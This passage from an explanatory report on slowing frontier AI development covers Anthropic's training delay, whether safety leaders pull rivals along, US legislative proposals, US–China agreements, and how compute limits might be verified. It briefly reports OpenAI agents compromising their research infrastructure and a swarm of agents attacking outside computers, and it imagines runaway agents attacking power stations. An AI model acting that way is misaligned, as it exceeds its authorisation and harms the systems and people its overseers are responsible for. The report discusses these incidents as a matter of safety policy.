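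In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated how much time these measures would gain. His figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, required from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
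| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can continue their other research and improve the methods they will use in January. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). These assessments are compatible, since a delay can reduce a company's lead and still make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

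Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. They had been recovering from a fall below their offer price the week before, and one day's trading is weak evidence of what investors think about safety. But the rise counts against the idea that a listed company cannot announce a delay without losing money.

### Which models have actually waited?

Several companies have held back models or training, though seldom because an earlier promise required it.

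| Date | What waited | Who decided | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Public release of the first Claude | Anthropic | Priority for safety research, and concern about speeding up the race |
| April–June 2026 | General release of a model as capable as Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Its hacking ability |
| June–July 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and the full release of GPT-5.6 | US government | Security concerns |
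| Summer 2026 | One kind of training, for two weeks | OpenAI | Its agents had compromised its research infrastructure |
| August 2026 | Use of Astra inside OpenAI | OpenAI | Possible dangerous hacking abilities |
| From November 2026 | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, and general release of new advanced ones | Anthropic | Security and alignment, with no incident behind it, according to Amodei |

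The charter, the 2023 letter and the White House accord did not delay any of these models. There is a stronger case that the frameworks have slowed development. OpenAI restricted Astra because of a suspected dangerous ability, which is how its framework is meant to work, and frameworks have led companies to add safeguards before releasing models. But a company can usually add those safeguards while it trains the next model.

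Four of the six cases affected who could use a model, and two affected training. OpenAI paused training after an accident, which leaves Anthropic's current delay as the only case in which a leading developer has postponed training in advance for safety. Amodei calls his company's voluntary steps experiments, so it could end them at any time.

### Does a careful leader pull rivals up?

Amodei founded Anthropic on the idea that a responsible company at the frontier could start a "race to the top". His November essay describes one way this works. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have the same effect, and rivals can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

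There is evidence for this. Other companies published safety frameworks soon after Anthropic did, and OpenAI agreed to embedded evaluators a month after Anthropic's announcement. The timing does not prove that Anthropic caused either, since governments and campaigners wanted the same things. The practices that rivals copied also did little to slow them down. Amodei's argument would be much stronger if OpenAI and Google adopted waiting periods of their own.

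Companies can copy a loophole as easily as a safeguard. OpenAI's clause about careless competitors appeared six months after Anthropic's.

Amodei admits a "real tension" in the strategy. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic faced this choice with the first Claude, a working chatbot that it had in the spring of 2022 and kept from the public. OpenAI set off the race anyway when it released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic gave up an early lead and delayed the race by a few months at most. Since then it has mostly chosen to compete at the front.

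A rough calculation shows how much Anthropic's good example would have to reduce the danger from AI to offset any speed-up the company causes. In Gan's model of three laboratories, a year of safety research reduces the danger of later systems by about 64%. If that figure were right and Anthropic's presence brought dangerous AI forward by six months, the lost research would make the danger about two-thirds greater. Anthropic's example would then have to reduce the danger by 40% across the whole industry. If its presence brought AI forward by only one month, a reduction of about 8% would be enough. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic speeds up AI or how much its example reduces the danger, so people who accept this reasoning can still disagree about whether its presence makes AI safer.

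Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". He also cites Amodei's remark that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is not in front. If so, Anthropic could keep much of its influence as a close second while speeding up the field less. The counterargument is that a company in second place gives up the decision about when the field slows down, because the leader can continue even if that company pauses.

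### What Congress might require

A law would bind every American developer at once, which would solve the problem that made most of these promises fail. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

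| Proposal | Who is behind it | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican supporter | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

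The approval required by the MONITOR Act would delay releases, but a developer that mainly wants a model to speed up its own research does not need to release it. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's speed limit because it could restrict the growth of capabilities directly. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would not begin until 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it this month, they would start in June 2028, three months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from earlier in 2026, compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

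Congress has passed none of the three, and Trump has resisted new safety rules. If he changed his mind, he could act faster through export controls, as the events of June showed. But export controls were designed to keep technology from foreigners, so a government that uses them to control releases at home may have to improvise the standards.

### Who should set the pace?

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", by which he meant that a company was trying to write the rules for its own benefit. Karpf, who is on the other side of politics, makes a similar charge and adds that Amodei did not delay Anthropic's listing despite his fears. Sacks wants companies to police themselves, while Karpf wants the government to do it. Karpf notes that Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks the agency could already do much more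 to hold AI companies responsible for the harm their products cause.

Parts of the plan count against the charge. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden small challengers. A waiting period on the most capable models would slow the leading company most, and that is currently Anthropic. Amodei also thinks states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that following the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, whereas a company seeking protection would normally want the opposite. Other parts give the charge more support. Anthropic already does much of the testing it wants the law to require, and officials who lack technical staff may have to rely on the companies to say what counts as safe. That is a reason to give the regulator its own experts and to keep companies from choosing their evaluators, but it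 is a weak reason to leave the pace of development to competition, because the companies would still set the pace, without any rules.

### Too slow for some and too fast for others

Others object that pacing would hand China the lead. Even with the tighter export controls that Amodei wants, the size of that risk depends on the pacing measure. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. If China kept up its present speed, a 14-day wait would use up about four weeks of that lead by the time AI could do most white-collar work. The 60-to-90-day wait would use up 3.5 to 5 months, leaving little room for error. China would probably slow down somewhat too, since its developers learn from American models. The objection is therefore weak against what Anthropic is doing now, but it carries considerable weight against a long American slowdown with nothing in return.

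Many people worried about AI think the current measures are far too weak. More than 100 protesters gathered at Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its listing to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI developers to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's first essay, Häggström thought the driver was offering to slow from 90 km/h to 50, which he considered still reckless. He now thinks the offer is closer to 85. If AI became extremely dangerous after six more generations of models, Anthropic's 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

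Whether slowing down is enough depends on how long it takes to learn to make superintelligence safe. If it takes a year or two, as Amodei hopes, slowing down could make an important difference. Lifland thinks it will probably take many years. America's lead is much shorter than that, so in his view the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing regardless, the United States would resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing.

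## What international agreements on AI have been proposed, and what has been agreed?

In Lifland's plan, the United States would pause and then offer China a joint slowdown. Researchers have proposed several agreements the two governments could negotiate. Some would end the race, others would set a common pace, and the least demanding would mainly make accidents and misunderstandings less likely.

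| Proposal | Effect on the race | Who has to join | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt before superintelligence | Stops it | The US and China, then nearly everyone | Sanctions, then disruption of their AI projects |
| Timed slowdown and restart | Both sides move at the same speed | The US and China, with other countries as observers | They risk losing their newest data centres |
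| One international project | Replaces the rivals with a single developer | Every country with frontier developers | Members shut down competing projects |
| Inspection agency | Continues within limits | Countries that trade in AI or chips | They lose access to chips and markets |
| Threatened sabotage | Makes an attempt to win too risky | Nobody | Rivals sabotage their AI projects |
| Incident alerts and warning signs | Continues until a warning sign appears | The US and China | No formal penalty |

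### Stopping before superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is an American group whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. Four of its researchers drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing until scientists know how to make superintelligence safe, which the researchers think could take decades.

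The treaty would limit how many calculations a developer may use to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ calculations, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and would have to accept monitoring.
- Below 10²², developers could do as they liked.

DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so the treaty would have banned it. People could keep using existing models. To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored building.

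A limit on training would not be enough by itself, because better methods cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability to about a third every year. At that rate, a training run at the lower limit could match a present-day run at the upper limit in a little over four years. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Work on specialised AI, such as self-driving cars, could continue.

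The coalition would offer countries that joined security and access to AI infrastructure, and pressure those that refused. Scher and colleagues think a deal between the United States and China alone would hold for only a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up.

The main objection to the treaty is that neither government is frightened enough to sign it. Scher and colleagues accept this, and suggest starting with small steps such as sharing information. They also warn that delay makes the treaty harder to enforce. Once developers have a model that can automate AI research, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks it gives them, so little time may be left for a treaty that mainly controls training.

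Critics also fear that governments would abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the current race threatens freedom more, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a good reply to people who would let the race continue, but it is less convincing as a reply to those who prefer a milder agreement.

### Slowing down and starting again

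In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" forecast, published *AI 2040*, a plan for a temporary halt. It is subtitled "Plan A" because it describes what the group thinks should happen, not what it expects. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, and a forum post, *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, describe this timetable.

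| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| Late 2020s | Both countries declare their computing power, and all new training stops while they negotiate |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise together |
| Mid-2030s | Developers stop at the level of the most brilliant humans and use these models to work out how to make superintelligence safe |
| About 2040 | If the models have proved trustworthy, governments give them some powers, such as blocking a reckless nuclear launch, and work on superintelligence begins |

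Existing companies would still train the models, but in data centres that both countries could audit. The companies would have to publish their algorithms, so that none could hide a dangerous discovery, but they would keep the models' weights secret, because terrorists or a hidden government project could use them.

To discourage cheating, Plan A would have China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia, where the other country's armed forces could easily reach them. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its computers abroad rather than let its rival capture them, so neither could use them to win the race that followed.

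The AI Futures Project prefers a restart to a long halt mainly because it doubts that a halt would last. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades, but the last of them expired in 2026. If an AI treaty had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. A long halt would also give a hidden project more time to succeed. The group concedes that a halt would be better if the treaty were stable and more capable models did little to help safety research.

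Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, has objected that Plan A stores up "dry tinder". The two countries would build many more data centres during the deal, so if it failed and the computers survived, AI could advance faster than if they had never signed. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, answers that the extra data centres are worth building only if hidden projects are a serious danger, inspections work and both sides can rely on the computers being destroyed if the deal fails. The plan is riskier than a halt in one respect, because it depends on an enforcement method that nobody has tried.

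### One project instead of several

Governments could end the race by moving all frontier AI development into one organisation, leaving no competitors. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium to do this. Its members would ban advanced AI development everywhere else and share the benefits. Like the international authority in the Baruch Plan for atomic energy, the consortium would do the dangerous work itself instead of monitoring others doing it.

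The project would have no competitor to fear, so it could spend as long on safety as its members wanted. But Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that it would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and, if it succeeded, could become powerful compared with any one of its members. Supporters can reply that a private company might otherwise hold the same power with far less oversight. Members could also limit what the project was allowed to build. They would still have to agree on where to put its computers and who could switch them off, and each might suspect the others of running a second project in secret.

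### An inspection agency

Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI suggested in May 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. The agency would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, check that it met safety standards and limit how developers could use the results. Companies could keep competing as long as they met those standards.

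Inspectors can report violations but need governments to punish violators. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes enforcing standards through trade. An international body would certify countries whose own regulators met its standards. Certified countries would refuse to buy products containing AI from uncertified countries or to sell them chips. Each country that joined would raise the cost of staying out, as happened with the Montreal Protocol's rules on CFCs.

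The main difficulty is deciding what inspectors should measure. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Supporters answer that inspectors can count chips, as nuclear inspectors track uranium. But a model's danger also depends on its developers' methods, so the agency would have to revise its limits as those methods improved.

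### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one country tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, by attacking data centres or their power supply. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", and believe major powers can already make such threats. No country would have to sign an agreement, but governments could make the arrangement safer by announcing in advance what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

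Critics reply that AI gives no warning as clear as a missile launch. Progress is gradual and mostly hidden, so a government might attack too late to matter, or attack a harmless project and start a war. Clear limits and inspections would reduce that danger, but governments that could agree on those would already be some way towards a treaty.

### Warning each other

The least demanding proposals would take effect only when something went wrong. If a runaway Chinese AI agent attacked American power stations, for example, the United States might think the Chinese government had ordered the attack. A direct line between the two governments would let Chinese officials explain what had happened and help stop the attack. Shlomit Wagman's proposal goes further, adding agreed warning signs that would oblige developers to slow or pause some of their work.

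A direct line between the US and China does not help if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister refused to take a call from the American defence secretary. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular talks would not force either government to answer a call or tell the truth, but they would require very little of them.

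### How would an agreement end?

A limit on AI would also delay its benefits, so countries would want to know when it would be lifted. Finke examined the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none includes conditions for deciding that it has achieved its purpose and should end. Their exit terms mainly cover a country that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

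Countries could sign the same treaty for different reasons. If one feared losing control of AI and another feared mass unemployment, progress in safety research might convince the first, but not the second, that it was time to resume developing AI. Finke therefore wants countries to say which dangers they are trying to reduce. He rates several conditions for raising a limit on computing power by how well they track the danger, how easily everyone could check them, how much freedom they leave governments and whether earlier treaties offer good precedents.

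| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the danger | Easy to check | Leaves governments free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A country withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
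| Safety has improved enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The condition that best tracks the danger is also hard to define. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI model produce harmful answers. None succeeded in all ten test cases, but when the public was invited to try, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early. Companies would also want to pass any such test whether or not their models were safe, and an opponent of AI could cause an incident to keep the limits in place.

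Finke proposes imposing the limits first and defining the conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering runaway AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the limits by two years or let the agreement end. This gives the most power to whichever country is keenest to resume, because it only has to refuse every proposal. If the limits instead continued until all the parties agreed to lift them, the most cautious country would have the most power.

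A country could leave the agreement on four months' notice if an extraordinary event threatened it. Finke chose four months because that is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. With a longer notice period, a country outside the agreement might catch up while members were still bound. The Washington Naval Treaty could require two years' notice because battleships took longer to build.

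### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2023 the United States and China were among 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm but set no limits on the technology. A year later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

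On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng agreed to set up this dialogue and a hotline for AI incidents. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reports that Bessent hoped the two sides would agree on the main risks, including runaway agents. Bessent also said AI laboratories could slow down whenever they liked, which suggests he did not see a joint slowdown as the purpose of the talks.

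Trump and Xi confirmed the plan at their Washington summit later that week. Each government published its own version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the alert channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

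Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls all AI "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term. The Chinese text does not use it. The two governments probably mean the same thing, but a binding treaty would need one definition, because under researchers' definition of superintelligence, the American text would not cover an incident involving an ordinary chatbot.

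Before the next meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new safeguards, because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to major operations. The narrower version would leave much more room for autonomous weapons. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention this agreement,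 but reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control.

Even a clear promise on military AI would be hard to rely on. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep humans in charge of launch decisions, because a weaker country might automate those decisions to make sure it could retaliate. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for that purpose. Such a promise also would not slow the development of more capable models.

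The summit did not end the technological rivalry. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres. Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

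The United States and China have announced a channel for raising the alarm, but not the warning signs or the promise to slow down that Wagman proposes. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If another swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers, as one did this year, nothing the governments have published would clearly require the United States to tell China, and neither country would have to slow down.

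### Britain's Manchester Compact

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

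The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the European Union, so it covers nearly all frontier developers. But its members decide by consensus and cannot bind one another, and Trump has just rejected global rules. The compact is therefore more likely to produce shared principles than a limit on development. The promise to disclose incidents could still help by giving more countries the information needed for a later agreement on warning signs.

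### Could rivals agree without trusting each other?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that an AI treaty was unrealistic. He thought any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see how much it could gain by winning the race. Each country would then suspect the other of preparing to break the treaty, since breaking it could bring a decisive advantage within months.

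Supporters of Plan A accept that neither country would trust the other. A contributor to Astral Codex Ten writes that a deal must be worthwhile for each side even if that side expects the other to cheat whenever possible. He thinks China could accept a deal because it is behind, and an enforced tie would be better for it than the likely result of a race.

A simple calculation supports him on China but shows why the United States may be harder to persuade. Suppose winning the race is worth 1, an even share of the benefits is worth 0.5, and losing or a disaster is worth 0. Suppose also that the United States has a 70% chance of winning a race, and that an agreement would leave a 5% risk of disaster. The agreement is then worth 0.475 to each country. China should accept it even if racing is safe, because a race is worth at most 0.3 to it. The United States should accept only if it thinks a race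 carries more than a 32% risk of disaster. If a disaster is worth −1 instead of 0, that threshold falls to about 16%.

Plan A avoids this problem by assuming that the American government makes only good decisions. The AI Futures Project expects the leading AI companies to oppose the deal strongly. One reader of its announcement doubted that a government worried enough to make a deal with China would leave superintelligence to private companies, as the plan does. These objections suggest that supporters have more work to do in Washington than in Beijing, though they don't show that an agreement is impossible. Scher and colleagues think leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger. Even then, each government would have to be confident of catching the other's violations before they produced a decisive lead.

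## Could a limit on AI development be verified, and how long would it hold?

To catch violations, each government would need to know where the other's AI chips are, what they are being used for and whether anyone is doing banned research. It would also have to find out early enough to respond. Researchers have proposed many methods, which vary in how ready they are and how much they reveal.

| What inspectors need to know | Method | Readiness in 2026 | What the inspected side gives away |
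|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Factory and sales records | Mostly available | Who owns chips, and how many |
| | Satellite images and building permits | In use for large sites | Very little |
| | Electricity records | Available if power companies cooperate | Who uses a lot of power |
| What the chips are doing | Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Usable now | Layout, customers and possibly methods |
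| | Devices that record network traffic | Parts exist, but the system needs development | Little, if the design works |
| Whether banned research is under way | Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Whatever staff know |
| | Automatic review of code | Similar tools exist for other purposes | Code, though inspectors would see only a verdict |

### Where are the chips?

New chips are the easiest to track, because TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect this to work for years, since nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today.

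Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to their owners. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. But identifying a chip's owner doesn't establish where the chip is, and a search of public sources for the largest data centres found sites holding only 15% of the chips.

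Satellite images can help monitor large data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an open database last updated on 23 November, uses them with permits to track construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check because company statements alone are not reliable enough. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs a conspicuous cooling plant. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Smaller sites resemble ordinary commercial buildings in both appearance and electricity use.

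The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would register anyone with more than 16 H100 chips. Satellites can reliably find only sites with about 600 times that many, so the treaty would depend on sales records and informants for all but the largest sites. Governments could practise by enforcing export controls, which raise the same problem of locating chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests video inspections, which are fairly well established. It also suggests a new method in which officials ask a buyer at short notice to send back particular chips, which the buyer could not do if it had passed them on to someone else.

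### What are the chips doing?

Inspectors can monitor the chips once they are in registered buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think on-site inspectors, cameras and power measurements would be enough, because inspectors could switch off any chips they could not check. This method also exposes the most secrets.

Devices on the network could reveal less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing one where a data centre connects to the outside world. The device would record the time and a "fingerprint" of all the data passing through. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data that changes if the data change, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it. Inspectors could later ask the owner to show that the work it declared matches the fingerprints.

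*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that inspectors check random samples of the records, rather than all of them, and repeat some of the work on several different machines. If one job in a hundred were falsely declared, checking 300 at random would catch at least one false declaration about 95% of the time.

Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that recording outside traffic would add less than 0.01% to the cost of a data centre, or under $1 million for one that cost $10 billion. Recording traffic inside the building would add 0.2–1.5%, or $20–150 million for the same data centre.

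The main obstacle to verifying a limit is the time needed to get monitoring technology ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Astral Codex Ten predicts that the monitoring technology for Plan A's temporary halt will take one to two years. A treaty signed next year would therefore probably have to start with human inspectors and switched-off chips.

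### Is anyone doing banned research?

Research leaves fewer traces than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a research ban or make it harder to violate. Scher, who also led the work on the draft treaty, cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

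Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone trying to build a better frontier model eventually needs many chips. Inspectors could review the code of every large training run for methods that nobody had used before the ban. They would not see the small experiments behind those methods, but they could stop researchers from using the results in a registered data centre.

Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find secret projects, and governments could use both immediately. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, as well as asylum for informants and their families. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff and lets members demand an inspection of any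 site at short notice, though no member has ever demanded one.

For known AI companies, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system would read a company's code and research documents and report to inspectors only whether it had found banned work. That would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would have to be sure the company had shown the AI system everything and that nobody had fooled it.

These methods would probably catch a large company that carried on as before, but might well miss a few people working quietly. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level, mostly because people tend to obey the law and investors would leave. He calls this figure speculative. Inspectors would also gain powers that a government could misuse to suppress critics or legitimate science.

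Whistleblowing becomes less useful as AI takes over research, because a secret project then needs chips but hardly any staff who might talk. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem, so a ban on research depends heavily on finding the chips.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party that breaks an agreement would need to gain a decisive lead. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment to keep its breakout time to a bomb at a year or more, which gave other governments time to react.

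*AI breakout time* (2026), a forum post, applies the same approach to AI. A treaty would define a dangerous level, such as AI that can fully automate its own improvement or help someone carry out a biological attack. It would set the limit far enough below that level that a skilled and well-funded violator would need two to three years to reach it. The proposed margin is this long because AI progress is hard to predict, and an estimated three years might turn out to be one year.

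The limit has to be lower than it would be if progress were steady. Better AI speeds up research on its successor, whereas enriched uranium does not help anyone enrich more. The last fifth of the way to the dangerous level therefore takes less time than the fifth before it.

### Why a pause gets easier to break

Breakout time can shrink even when both sides keep their promises. Suppose that a secret effort needs four years' worth of research at the speed its country could manage when the pause began, and that research capacity doubles every year as the country adds chips. If the effort starts s years into the pause and lasts T years, it succeeds when

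2ˢ(2ᵀ − 1)/0.69 = 4

An effort to cheat that starts as soon as the pause begins would take about 1.9 years. One that starts a year into the pause would take 1.3 years, after two years 0.8, and after three years 0.4, or about five months. The time shrinks even though the gap in capability stays the same, since neither side's AI improves during the pause. An inspection system that needs a year to uncover cheating would therefore catch the first effort in time but would be far too slow to catch one that starts three years in.

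This calculation assumes that the cheater can use the new chips. If inspectors follow every new chip, a hidden project has only the chips it already had, and the same effort takes four years no matter when it starts. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that a well-run Chinese effort could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear proof, with a middle estimate of about 0.5%. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, a project with 0.5% of the total would work at about 7% of the speed of one with all of it, so a year's progress would take 14 years. Astral Codex Ten likewise reports that a hidden project would need more than a decade.

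Growth in computing power also makes inspection harder. If 100,000 hidden chips would be dangerous, inspectors have to account for 99.5% of all chips when the world has 20 million, but 99.95% when it has 200 million.

### How long would both sides keep paying?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks when two countries would stop finding a pause worthwhile. In his model, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year, as in the example above. A country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because most of its progress comes from copying and there is less to copy as it gets closer.

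In Gan's main example, a pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1, and cheating without being caught in time is worth 3.2. A cheater that is caught in time ends up in a race. A country therefore gains nothing by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%. As catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance that high, which costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for inspections, because that is the difference in value between a pause and a race.

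| Months into the pause | Time a secret effort needs to catch up | Average time in which inspectors must find it | Cost of inspections to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 1.80 |

A 32% chance of catching the secret effort in time is enough, so the average search can take longer than the effort itself. Late in the 19th month, the cost of adequate inspections passes 1.5, and the two countries would then rather race than pay for them.

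The pause in this example lasts three years. Plan A's pause would last five years, a length Gan discusses but does not test separately. In his test of a six-year pause with slower AI development, cooperation still stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. On these assumptions, a five-year pause would fail with more than three years left, unless its terms improved.

| Change to the main example | How long cooperation lasts |
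|---|---|
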